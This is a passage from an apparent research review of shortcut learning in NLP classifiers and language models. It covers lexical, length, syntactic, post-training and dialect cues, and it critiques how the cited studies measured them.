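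Wang and colleagues first identify the words a trained sentiment classifier relies on. The classifier, BERT, condenses each review into a single representation before classifying it, and its *attention scores* indicate how much weight each word receives in that step. They average each word's scores over a dataset and apply a deduction for rare words. The resulting list might contain both "terrific" and "Spielberg".

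They then run the same classifier on a second dataset, rescale both sets of scores to between 0 and 1, and subtract each word's score in one dataset from its score in the other. They treat words with a large difference as possible shortcuts. "Spielberg", for example, should matter only in film reviews, while "terrific" should matter in restaurant reviews too.

This comparison also flags genuine opinion words like "delicious" as possible shortcuts, because they are rare in film reviews. The last step filters out such words by replacing each flagged word with near-synonyms and checking whether the classifier's accuracy changes. In one kitchen review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive, which suggests that the classifier was relying on the word itself.

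Three annotators judged whether the 50 highest-ranked words at each stage really determined the sentiment. The table gives the percentage of those words they judged to be shortcuts.

| Reviews | Important words | After comparing datasets | After replacing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (SST-2) | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| Businesses (Yelp) | 18 | 30 | 56 |
| Kitchen products (Amazon) | 78 | 100 | 100 |

Comparing datasets helped, but the replacement step helped more for films and businesses. Confirmed shortcuts included "sitcom" for films, "pancakes" and "patio" for businesses, and brand names such as "Pyrex" for kitchen products.

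The method misses spurious words that matter in both datasets, which are likely when the datasets share a protocol. For example, vague words such as "person" are common in entailed hypotheses both in SNLI and in the similar data that GPT-4 wrote. A classifier could give "person" a high score in both datasets, and the subtraction would remove it from the list of possible spurious words. The replacement step couldn't restore it, because that step examines only the words that remain. The method therefore can't show that spurious words rarely recur across datasets, because that assumption is built into how it selects them.

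The annotators couldn't catch this problem either, because they saw only the words the method had selected. Wang and colleagues did test the method against a known list of 12 gendered words, in a separate task of predicting from biographies whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician. The method's top 50 words included 9 of the 12. This is a better test of what the method misses, but it doesn't involve a cue shared by two datasets.

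In the review experiments, Wang and colleagues masked the method's confirmed shortcuts during both training and testing, and tested each classifier on a different kind of review. Masking changed accuracy by −0.6 to +1.4 points. A classifier trained on kitchen reviews may rely on "Pyrex", but this can do little harm in film reviews, where the word hardly ever appears.

### Topic words in argument mining

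Researchers had a similar problem in argument mining before models like BERT existed. In this task, a system has to find sentences that support or oppose a position on a given topic. *TACAM* (2019) describes the usual test, which uses more than 25,000 sentences on eight controversial topics. In the *in-topic* version, the training and test sentences cover the same topics. In the *cross-topic* version, the system has to find arguments on a topic that is not in the training sentences.

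A topic word can be a useful cue when a model is tested on topics it saw in training, but useless on new ones. *Cross-topic Argument Mining from Heterogeneous Sources Using Attention-based Neural Networks* (2018) reports that as sentences on the test topic were gradually added to the training data, models found more of the real arguments but also accepted more sentences that weren't arguments. The paper concludes that the models had begun to emphasise topic-related information over features that work for any topic.

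Avoiding topic words does not solve the problem. Of the 100 false alarms the researchers examined from the cross-topic version, 42 were sentences unrelated to the topic. The model also missed arguments that discussed related matters without naming the topic. A system therefore needs information about what a topic involves, which training on other topics may not provide.

### Length in fake-news and sarcasm detection

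Every text has a length, so length can't be absent from a new dataset the way a brand name can. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) took two datasets for each of three tasks, trained a multilingual version of RoBERTa on one and tested it on the other, then swapped the two. In the table, the target class is fake news in the first four rows and sarcasm or irony in the last two.

| Training data | Average words, target class | Average words, other class | Accuracy on same dataset (%) | Accuracy on paired dataset (%) |
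|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ax-to-Grind (Urdu news) | 117 | 35 | 92.9 | 50.1 |
| Notri-Fact (Urdu news) | about 170 | about 160 | 95.3 | 77.3 |
| WELFake (English news) | 893 | 679 | 98.8 | 50.0 |
| ISOT (English news) | 429 | 395 | 100.0 | 50.1 |
| Sarcasm Corpus V2 (forum posts) | 42 | 56 | 78.7 | 64.0 |
| TweetEval Irony (tweets) | 13.8 | 13.7 | 68.5 | Unclear |

In the Urdu pair, a model seems to have carried a length shortcut over to a dataset that doesn't share it. Fake articles in Ax-to-Grind are more than three times as long as real ones, apparently because the real ones are brief news reports. In Notri-Fact, real and fake articles are almost the same length, but all are long by Ax-to-Grind's standards. The model trained on Ax-to-Grind classified 99.7% of Notri-Fact's articles as fake, although only half were. The model trained on Notri-Fact, where length is nearly useless for telling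 the classes apart, transferred much better.

Length may have caused the failure, but this hasn't been established. When Haroon cut every Ax-to-Grind article to at most 50 words and retrained the model, accuracy within that dataset fell only from 92.9% to 92.2%, so other cues work almost as well there. He didn't test the retrained model on Notri-Fact. If length caused the failure, the retrained model should do much better on Notri-Fact than the original, at least when the Notri-Fact articles are shortened too.

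Length probably doesn't explain the English results, because the model read only the first 256 word pieces of each text. WELFake articles average 1,127 pieces and ISOT articles 558, so most articles in both datasets would have been the same length once cut. Haroon's other explanation is more convincing for ISOT. All of ISOT's real articles come from the news agency Reuters, so a model can learn to recognise the agency's style, which helps little with WELFake's more varied sources.

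Results on sarcasm detection give further reason for doubt. Sarcastic forum posts are shorter than other posts, so a model that had learned to treat short text as sarcastic should label nearly every tweet ironic and score about 48%. The model trained on forum posts scored 64.0% on tweets, not far below the 68.5% of a model trained on tweets.

Errors in the paper are another reason for caution. It reports scores near zero for the failed transfers and describes them as averages over both classes, but on balanced data a model that always gives the same answer would score about 0.33 on that measure. It also describes the test from tweets to forum posts as a repeated failure, but elsewhere reports that a technical error prevented the test. The word counts are more reliable evidence. Fake articles are longer than real ones in all four news datasets, but by a factor that ranges from about 1.06 to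 3.4, and in the forum posts the target class is shorter.

### Which cues recur

Datasets for the same task can share a kind of shortcut, but the particular words that serve as shortcuts mostly differ. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) lists the seven words most strongly associated with correct options in each of two multiple-choice datasets, RACE and ReClor. The two lists share no words. The RACE list includes "and", "above", "b" and "c", perhaps because of options such as "both B and C", while the ReClor list includes "result", "motive" and "not". Yet when training examples could be solved using either the top word or word overlap, BERT and RoBERTa came to rely more on the top word in both datasets. Negation is an exception because it predicts the label in more than one inference dataset, though not in all of them.

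Overlap recurs more widely. It predicts entailment in SNLI and MNLI, and training on any of the four question-answering datasets that Mikula and colleagues compared produces a preference for answers near the question's words. Shared instructions don't explain the second case well, because the people who wrote TriviaQA's questions weren't looking at the documents. A simpler explanation is that passages tend to repeat some of a question's words near its answer. If so, the correlation comes from the task itself, which fits the view that a correlation recurs wherever its source does. However, the model trained on Natural Questions showed no measurable reliance on two other forms of overlap, keyword match and shared words.

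Length often predicts the label, but the direction and strength of the correlation depend on how people collected the texts. Longer hypotheses tend to be neutral in SNLI, longer articles tend to be fake in Ax-to-Grind, and longer forum posts tend to be sincere. A rule about length learned from one dataset is therefore unreliable in another.

A shortcut can be easy to learn and still have little effect, as with the position of the answer. Shinoda and colleagues trained models on examples where the answer was in the first sentence, was in the sentence most similar to the question, and was the only name of the right type. They then tested the models on examples where only one of these conditions held. On both SQuAD and Natural Questions, BERT and RoBERTa did best when that condition was the answer being in the first sentence. But in Mikula's experiments with the full training sets, none of the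 four models showed any measurable reliance on position. Shinoda and colleagues found that the easier a shortcut is to learn, the smaller the share of counterexamples needed to suppress it, and ordinary question-answering data contains many answers outside the first sentence.

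## Whether syntactic cues carry over to new subject areas

Word overlap misleads models in both inference and question answering, and two of the three overlap rules in HANS also depend on sentence structure. The first rule considers only which words are shared, regardless of their order. The *subsequence* rule requires the shared words to form an unbroken run, and the *constituent* rule also requires that run to be a complete phrase. In "The doctor near the actor danced", the words "the actor danced" are adjacent but don't form a phrase, so the subsequence rule wrongly predicts that the sentence entails "The actor danced", while the constituent rule doesn't apply.

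McCoy and colleagues call all three rules syntactic, but a model that ignores word order can follow the one about shared words. Such a model failed all three parts of HANS in their tests, because every subsequence and every constituent also consists of shared words. A model can therefore fail the subsequence and constituent parts without learning anything about syntax.

The training data favours the syntactic rules more heavily. In MNLI, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs that support the rule about shared words and 261 that contradict it, a ratio of about 8 to 1. For subsequences, the counts were 1,274 and 72, or about 18 to 1. The 261 contradicting pairs may do little to stop a model from learning the rule, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those with a separate rule about negation.

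None of these rules refers to a topic, so models trained on MNLI's varied genres unsurprisingly apply them to HANS's sentences about doctors and lawyers. Training against the rules also carries over to some extent. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI, BERT improved greatly on short comparative sentences from another dataset, which had a different vocabulary and a construction absent from HANS, but only modestly on long ones.

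But the added examples could create a new shortcut. In one run, they included passive premises that did not entail the hypothesis but none that did. BERT then misclassified every passive example in which the premise did entail the hypothesis, probably because it had learned to associate passive premises with non-entailment. Unlike overlap, which predicts entailment in many datasets, this association came entirely from the choice of examples.

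### Sentence templates for different kinds of fact

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied *syntactic templates*, which are frequent sequences of parts of speech, and their association with subject areas. "Where is Paris located?" and the meaningless "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" both consist of an adverb, a verb, a name and a past participle. If most training questions with that structure are about geography, a model could use the structure alone to guess that the answer is a country. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* reports that a model answered "France" to both questions.

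To test this under controlled conditions, Shaib and colleagues built a training set from Wikipedia facts that each link a subject to an object, such as Langarud County to Iran. The set has 21,606 examples with 10,225 subjects and covers 17 kinds of fact, including country, occupation and genre, each treated as a separate subject area. Each area has its own template, whose wording gives no hint of the subject matter. The researchers then fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open family of language models, on this set.

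For testing, they wrote five versions of each template. These are the versions for the country area:

| Version | Example | Same structure | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France | Yes | Yes |
| Synonym | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to France | Yes | Yes |
| Antonym | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with France | Yes | No |
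| Disfluent | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under France | Yes | No |
| Paraphrase | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and France | No | Yes |

The models had to supply the object, here "France". The template came from the same area as the fact in half of the comparison and from a different area in the other half, where a fact about a country might appear in the template for genres. The table gives accuracy in percent for the versions of OLMo-2 trained as assistants.

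| Version | 1B, same area | 1B, other area | 7B, same area | 7B, other area | 13B, same area | 13B, other area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 93 | 42 | 92 | 51 | 94 | 40 |
| Synonym | 91 | 40 | 91 | 43 | 93 | 42 |
| Antonym | 90 | 41 | 90 | 49 | 93 | 56 |
| Disfluent | 24 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase | 53 | 44 | 75 | 63 | 84 | 50 |

The models' scores fell by 41 to 54 points when the exact template was moved to another area, and the largest model's score fell the most. OLMo-2 models without assistant training showed similar drops. Within the same area, the smallest model scored 90% with antonyms but only 53% with paraphrases, so a change of structure hurt it far more than a supposed change of meaning. This gap had mostly disappeared at 13B.

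The antonym scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the antonyms don't clearly reverse the meaning. To "lack a superficial detachment" from France is, if anything, to be attached to it, so a model that took every word into account could still answer "France".

The neutral wording also doesn't specify which fact about Paris should complete the sentence, so the template is the main clue to the kind of answer. Using that clue is reasonable on this training set and becomes a mistake only when the template appears with a different kind of fact. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn to associate a structure with a subject area, but not how often they learn to do so from ordinary training data.

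Disfluent prompts keep the sequence of parts of speech, so the models' low scores on them suggest that the models weren't relying on that sequence alone. Shaib and colleagues suggest that the models may have overfitted to well-formed sentences. Another possibility is that they recognised small grammatical words. The antonym version of the country template keeps "is", "to", "a" and "with" from the exact version, while the disfluent version keeps only "to". Content words may matter too. Paraphrases have a different structure from the training sentences, yet moving them to another subject area lowered the 13B model's accuracy from 84% to 50%. In the country template, at least, the paraphrase keeps the words "fundamental association".

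### Memorised pairs as a rival explanation

Memorisation can't be the whole explanation for these results. A model that has memorised the pair "Paris" and "France" might answer "France" to almost any sentence about Paris. Shaib and colleagues argue that such a model would do well with every version of every template, including those from other areas, but the tested models did much worse between areas. Memorisation could still explain part of the results, since the models got 40% to 51% of the answers right with an exact template from the wrong area.

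In training, the answer to one template was always a type of thing. When Shaib and colleagues used that template with Tarn-et-Garonne, which is in France, the model wrongly answered "river", and for Catalonia, which is in Spain, it answered "province". A learned association between the template and types of thing can explain these errors, but memorised pairs can't.

A model could learn to infer the subject area from syntactic structure in any training set where subject areas differ in phrasing. Which structure goes with which area depends on the dataset, so there is no reason to expect the same pairing elsewhere. In the terms used earlier, the shortcut can carry over to facts from a new area even though the correlation doesn't recur there.

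### Tests on released models

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they hadn't trained. They used tasks from FlanV2, a collection that turns existing datasets into instructions with a fixed set of templates. The table gives percent accuracy on two of these tasks, sentiment classification of short messages (Sentiment140) and natural language inference (E-SNLI), with synonym versions of the instructions.

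| Model | Sentiment140, same area | Sentiment140, other area | E-SNLI, same area | E-SNLI, other area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85 | 48 | 61 | 46 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 33 | 33 | 84 | 81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 44 | 53 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 69 | 36 | 44 | 21 |

Three of the four models did much worse with templates from another area, but Llama-4-Maverick did not. Shaib and colleagues think Llama had memorised the E-SNLI examples. A model that could do the task however the instruction was phrased would also score about the same with templates from either area, but it should do poorly when the instruction makes no sense. Llama scored 60% with disfluent instructions from the same area and 56% with those from another.

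Other results are harder to interpret. On E-SNLI, GPT-4o did better with disfluent, nonsensical instructions (89%) than with synonyms (44%). Llama showed the same pattern on Sentiment140 (83% and 33%). Prompts in this task list the possible answers, which may be enough for a model to guess what to do. The samples may also have been very small, since all of Llama's Sentiment140 scores are close to multiples of one sixth or one ninth.

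A more basic problem is how the test defines an area. Shaib and colleagues couldn't tell which templates each model had seen with which examples. They therefore counted a template as belonging to the same area if the model answered correctly with its exact wording, and to another area if it answered wrongly. They also removed examples that a model got right with every template. But a model that fails with one wording will probably fail with a close synonym of it. The drops could therefore appear even if the model had never associated a structure with an area, for example because some instructions may be confusing.

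Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama speculative because they couldn't confirm that these models were trained on FlanV2. Of the models tested, only OLMo-2-7B is known to have been trained on it. The fine-tuning experiment is much better evidence because it controlled which structures appeared with which facts.

### Incidental features of post-training datasets

*Post-training* turns a language model into an assistant, using data that developers assemble from many separate datasets. Each dataset is meant to teach one behaviour, but its prompts may also share a style or format that other datasets lack. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models learn to associate these incidental features with the behaviour. They worked mainly with Tülu 3, an assistant built on Llama 3.1, because its training data is public.

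The first tool searches for failures. A language model writes prompts that combine up to five features, such as formal wording or a restriction on the answer's format. Another model scores how inappropriate each response is, and the search then favours the features of prompts that drew the worst responses. The second tool compares a bad response with descriptions of responses in the training data, finds the 1,000 most similar, and counts the features their prompts share.

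The search found that Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code in response to formally worded prompts that didn't ask for any. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset. In the second tool's results, 831 of the 1,000 matches came from prompts with highly formal vocabulary. The model had apparently learned to associate formal wording with code, and it applied that association even to a question about language.

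Two experiments changed the format of test questions but not their content. One used LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics. In one of Tülu 3's maths datasets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the others, and 65% of the responses use the Python library sympy. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it sometimes makes up the output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to questions from another maths dataset, the model used sympy 50% more often and its accuracy fell.

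The other experiment reformatted 1,500 logical reasoning questions to look like Tülu 3's data-extraction tasks, with headings such as "Context:". Those tasks usually require a very short answer, but the reformatted questions did not. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average, often a single word without any working, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Responses from Qwen2-7B, which had different training, changed little in length or accuracy. The new format was probably not harder in itself, and Tülu 3 probably learned to associate it with short answers from its training data.

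These results are correlational, but Murray and colleagues also retrained models to test the cause. In about 250 training examples, the response corrects a false claim about an invention, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" Tülu 3 had learned to reject true claims in the same form. For example, it denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing these examples or adding questions about real inventions made such errors less common, and the retrained models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

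Removing the rest of the dataset that contained the 250 examples also made the model reject true claims less often. Those other examples teach the model to challenge users in other ways, so the effect of one cue can depend on other data that encourages the same behaviour.

A simpler test used a phrase that has no effect on accuracy. Tülu 3 often ends its answers to two-part maths questions with "I hope it is correct". The phrase appears in 93% of the training examples with that format, more than 100,000 in all. Models trained on the same examples without the phrase never used it.

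All three sizes of Tülu 3 (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters), which share the same fine-tuning data, showed the effects that Murray and colleagues measured, though the smallest did so most consistently. Later stages of training strengthened some effects and weakened others, but generally didn't remove them.

These shortcuts transfer more easily between subjects than between conversational settings. Murray and colleagues found that the model rejected fewer true claims when other exchanges came before the questions about real inventions, even if those exchanges were examples of rejection. They suggest that the model had learned the pattern for short, standalone questions, and that any preceding text made the input less like its training data.

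### Phrasing cues without a common structure

The search also found inappropriate behaviour in commercial models, including one case where small changes in phrasing had extreme effects. Murray and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to confirm a simple sum, using many different wordings and repeating each one 20 times. The model always answered "no" to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" The questions have the same meaning and the same sequence of parts of speech, so a syntactic template can't explain the difference. Murray and colleagues saw no clear pattern of syntax or formatting across the wordings, and they couldn't trace the behaviour to its source without access to the training data.

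Researchers who can edit the training data can make an arbitrary word into a cue. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, studied Olmo-3-7B before it was trained as an assistant. In a late stage of this earlier training, 83% of the synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning begin with "Okay". Starting the model's response with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay" raised its accuracy on a set of maths problems from 42% to 78%.

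Wang and colleagues then repeated a shorter version of that training stage, with "okay" replaced by "chicken" throughout the data. Accuracy on responses that began with "Chicken" was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% when they left the data unchanged. The retrained model still used "chicken" for the bird and the food in other contexts. Instructions in the prompt worked similarly. After they replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the data, the instruction "Think duck duck goose" gave 17% accuracy and "Think step by step" gave 15%.

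"Chicken" has no natural connection with mathematical reasoning, so the model must have learned the association from the data. But removing a cue from one stage of training may not remove its effect. "Okay" still gave 38.3% on the model trained with "chicken", probably because the model had already learned to associate "okay" with reasoning at an earlier stage.

Training with a single instruction can make a model less sensitive to that instruction's exact wording, although these experiments might suggest the opposite. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) used one fixed instruction to fine-tune each model to judge whether a passage answers a search query, then measured how much its performance varied across paraphrases of that instruction. In Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the variation fell by 54% to 71%.

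This is consistent with the results on templates. An instruction that is the same in every training example can't help a model predict which passages are relevant, so the model is unlikely to learn to rely on its wording. But the templates in the OLMo-2 experiment differed between subject areas and indicated what kind of answer to give.

The effect was less clear in Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter model. The change in variation was too small to distinguish from zero, but it differed reliably depending on which instruction Choi had used in training. On a second task, judging products for relevance to a search, fine-tuning seemed to make the model more sensitive to phrasing when Choi scored its written answers, but not when Choi compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible labels. The tests on GPT-4o and the other released models also scored written answers, so some of the unevenness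 in their results could come from the scoring method.

Prompts can also affect performance without any known correlation in the training data. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find instructions that were unrelated to a task but improved a model's accuracy on it. Most of these prompts worked poorly on other tasks. When Olmo-3-7B was tested on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, prompts found on GSM8K itself gave 90% accuracy, those found on another maths dataset gave 85%, and those found on medical questions gave 14%. Answer format may explain part of that last result, since the medical questions are multiple-choice and the maths problems are not.

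A prompt can work on several tasks even if prompts found on a single task transfer poorly. Batorski and colleagues searched on seven datasets at once and found prompts with which Olmo-3-7B scored 89% on GSM8K and 49% on the medical questions, about the same as with prompts chosen for each dataset separately. On some of the other datasets, the shared prompts did much worse. The prompts' subject matter may hardly matter. In a test on difficult science questions, strings of gibberish with a minimal instruction about the answer's format worked about as well as readable prompts.

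## Whether social cues behave like lexical ones

A group name is a word, so a classifier can spot "gay" in a comment as easily as "not" in a hypothesis. Dialect also shows largely in vocabulary. These social cues differ from negation and word overlap mainly in where their correlations come from. People who abuse minorities tend to name them, and annotators who don't know a dialect may mistake its ordinary expressions for abuse. A third social cue, the user's stated opinion, matters for AI assistants. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of answers, and raters may prefer answers that agree with their own opinions.

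Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) argue in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* that the artifacts in natural language inference data mostly arise while people create a dataset, whereas the biases in toxicity data come from society. If so, pretraining text may contain the same biases as toxicity data, and a model could learn them before it sees a labelled example.

### Group names

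Zhou and colleagues sorted words that often trigger toxicity classifiers into three kinds and measured how strongly each kind predicts the label in 86,000 tweets, 37% of them toxic. They also trained RoBERTa-large on the tweets and measured how often it mislabeled harmless tweets containing these words as toxic (its false positive rate).

| Kind of word | Correlation with the toxic label | False positive rate (%) |
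|---|---|---|
| Neutral names for minorities ("gay", "Muslim") | 0.04 | 10.2 |
| Slurs and reclaimed names for minorities | 0.26 | 85.7 |
| Swear words that name no group | 0.67 | 64.7 |

The correlation of 0.04 understates the effect of neutral names, because only about 4% of the tweets contain one. By a rough calculation from the published figures, about 47% of those tweets are toxic, against 37% of the rest, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.5. In CivilComments, the toxicity rates for comments that refer to homosexual people and for all comments give an odds ratio of about 4.6. The first figure covers many groups and the second covers one that attracts a lot of abuse, so the two aren't fully comparable. But the correlation seems to recur with quite different strength. (The rate of 85.7% for slurs equals six in seven and probably comes from very few tweets, since nearly all tweets with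 these words are toxic.)

The same experiments show that a correlation in the data poorly predicts how much a model relies on a social cue, as with lexical cues. In a training subset containing only tweets that were easy for a model to classify, the correlation between neutral names and toxicity rose from 0.04 to 0.08, yet a model trained on that subset gave fewer false positives on tweets with neutral names. That model was also less accurate overall on tweets with trigger words, so the drop in false positives may not mean that it learned anything better.

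Training a classifier not to rely on one cue can also increase its errors on text with another. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier together with a simple model that saw only swear words, so that the classifier would learn to use other features. False positives fell sharply on tweets with swear words but rose from 10.2% to 14.0% on tweets with neutral names, and overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%.

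### Dialect

African American English is a dialect used by many, but not all, African Americans and by some other people. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) estimated from the words in a tweet how likely it was to be in this dialect. The estimate correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one dataset of tweets and at 0.35 with "abusive" in another.

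A classifier trained on the first dataset wrongly labeled 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English (English with vocabulary typical of white users). A classifier trained on the second dataset wrongly labeled 26.0% of the non-abusive tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in white-aligned English.

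The shortcut carried over to other tweets. On 56 million tweets not selected for toxicity, the first classifier gave the label "offensive" an average probability of 38.7% for African American English and 18.5% for white-aligned English. On tweets from people who reported their race, the averages were 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors. These collections have no toxicity labels, so Sap and colleagues had to assume that neither dialect is more toxic on average.

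The correlation also recurs across datasets. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of tweets, and all five tended to label tweets in African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English. These results are more consistent than those for negation in inference data, but all five datasets come from Twitter.

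Part of the dialect cue is probably lexical. Sap and colleagues report that Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%. Speakers of the dialect regard both as harmless. A classifier that had learned only to penalise swear words would also mistake the first sentence for a toxic one. The builders of one of the two datasets also searched for tweets using a list of hate-speech terms, which makes such words more common in the data.

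SNLI's cues came from how workers wrote, and its labels were usually right, but with dialect the label itself may be wrong. Sap and colleagues asked workers whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone. Workers answered "yes" 42.5% of the time when they saw only the text and 33.1% when they also saw the likely dialect. A classifier that copies the text-only judgements is marked correct for doing so on any test set that the same kind of workers labelled, so ordinary test accuracy can't reveal the problem.

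According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports that, contrary to expectation, annotators' race did not affect their ratings of posts in the dialect.

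If wrong labels are the cause, correcting them should work better than training a model to ignore dialect. Zhou and colleagues found some support for this. They used GPT-3 to translate tweets into the majority dialect and relabelled a toxic tweet as harmless if a classifier judged its translation harmless. A model trained on the new labels showed less dialect bias, while standard debiasing methods left much of the bias in place. They present the relabelling method as a proof of concept. It could mislabel a toxic tweet as harmless if the translation removes a real insult.

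Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had more success by training a classifier to detect toxicity while relying less on signals of African American English. This substantially reduced false positives on text in the dialect, with little loss in detecting hate speech.

Recent work finds bias in the same direction outside toxicity detection. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested *reward models*, which learn from human ratings to score a language model's responses. They compared texts in African American Language, another name for the dialect, with matching texts in White Mainstream English. The reward models agreed with human preferences 4% less on average for the African American Language texts, and often gave those texts lower scores. The models also favoured replies in mainstream English when the prompt was in the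 dialect.

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) describes a test of which negative adjectives ten language models associate with speakers of different varieties of English. For African American English, nine models showed raised negative associations when the speaker was a prospective neighbour, and all ten did when the speaker was a roommate. No model showed them for a standard variety in either scenario. Because the models come from several parts of the world, the paper infers that the cause is the web text they have in common. That is plausible, but the models may also share data from later training, and nobody tested the explanation by retraining a model on different text.

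### What pretraining contributes

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) altered RoBERTa before fine-tuning it to predict a person's occupation from an online biography or to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. They also measured the model's stereotypes before fine-tuning, such as how strongly it associated "nurse" with "she" and how negatively it completed sentences about people from a particular group.

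They then tried to weaken the stereotypes by removing a "bias" component from the model's word representations, adding random noise, or starting from random parameters with no pretraining. In the biography task, this made little difference after fine-tuning. However strongly they applied the first method, the classifier was about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". They had deleted the pronouns, so the model must have used other words. In the toxicity task, noise or a lack of pretraining modestly reduced the typical bias, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink.

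The fine-tuning data predicted the final bias better than RoBERTa's negative associations did. For a given group name, a 10% increase in the prevalence of toxic mentions went with a 6.3% rise in false positives, while a one-standard-deviation increase in RoBERTa's negative associations with the name went with a 3.7% rise. The comparison is only approximate because the two increases are in different units.

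Steed and colleagues also removed mentions of 50 group names from the Wikipedia training data. If the model had learned its bias only from that data, the bias should have disappeared. It did disappear in the model without pretraining, whose new pattern of bias across the names had a correlation of 0.09 with the original. For the pretrained model, the correlation was 0.93. Steed and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa associates sentences containing "gay" with toxicity because of how people use the word online.

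Either source therefore seems to be enough to produce the bias on its own. Changing the pretrained model has little effect because the fine-tuning data contains the bias too, and deleting the names from the fine-tuning data has little effect because RoBERTa already has negative associations with them. An experiment that changes only one source will underestimate that source's importance.

A model can link a group name with hostility during pretraining, so the shortcut can appear even if the fine-tuning data never mentions the group. The negation cue in natural language inference is different because a model would normally learn it only from labelled pairs.

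Reduced bias may also carry over from one task to another. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes a method that fine-tunes a model on one task with a penalty for bias, then on another without the penalty. Steed and colleagues say the first step can reduce bias in the later task, but they caution that their own findings may not extend to dialect or to tasks other than classification.

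### One procedure on several tasks

Most of these studies examine one kind of cue at a time, each with its own measure. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava applied one procedure to inference, toxicity and sentiment.

First, GPT-4o reads small batches of unlabelled training examples and suggests surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a short function that returns true or false for any text, such as a test for whether the hypothesis contains "no" or "never". A second language model checks the code. For MNLI, this step produced 625 candidates, and removing faulty and duplicate ones left 172.

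The code then runs on 5,000 training examples. A candidate feature is kept if it predicts a label with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 in one part of the data and in a held-out part. Ten of the remaining features are then chosen using a score that combines odds ratio, precision and frequency.

The last step tests whether a model relies on the feature. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the feature without changing the correct label, and the code confirms that it is gone. Ravuru and Srivastava count a feature as used if removing it lowers the model's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant. The table gives the results for MNLI, and the changes it lists appear to be for BERT.

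| Feature | Label | Odds ratio | Change after removal (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| Over half of the words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Both |
| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | Both |
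| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| Absolute terms in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

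The last row is only weak evidence that models ignore a strong cue, though Ravuru and Srivastava treat it as a striking example. The average change of 7.4 points is almost as large as the change for negation, which they count as a cue that models use. The test had only 27 pairs, compared with 421 for negation, and they calculate that a test that small would detect an effect of the observed size only about a third of the time.

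The rest of the table is better evidence that how much a model relies on a feature doesn't depend on how predictive the feature is. Overlap has some of the lowest odds ratios, but removing it produces the largest changes. Each change is only an upper limit on a feature's effect, though, because the edits remove several features together when they occur in the same example.

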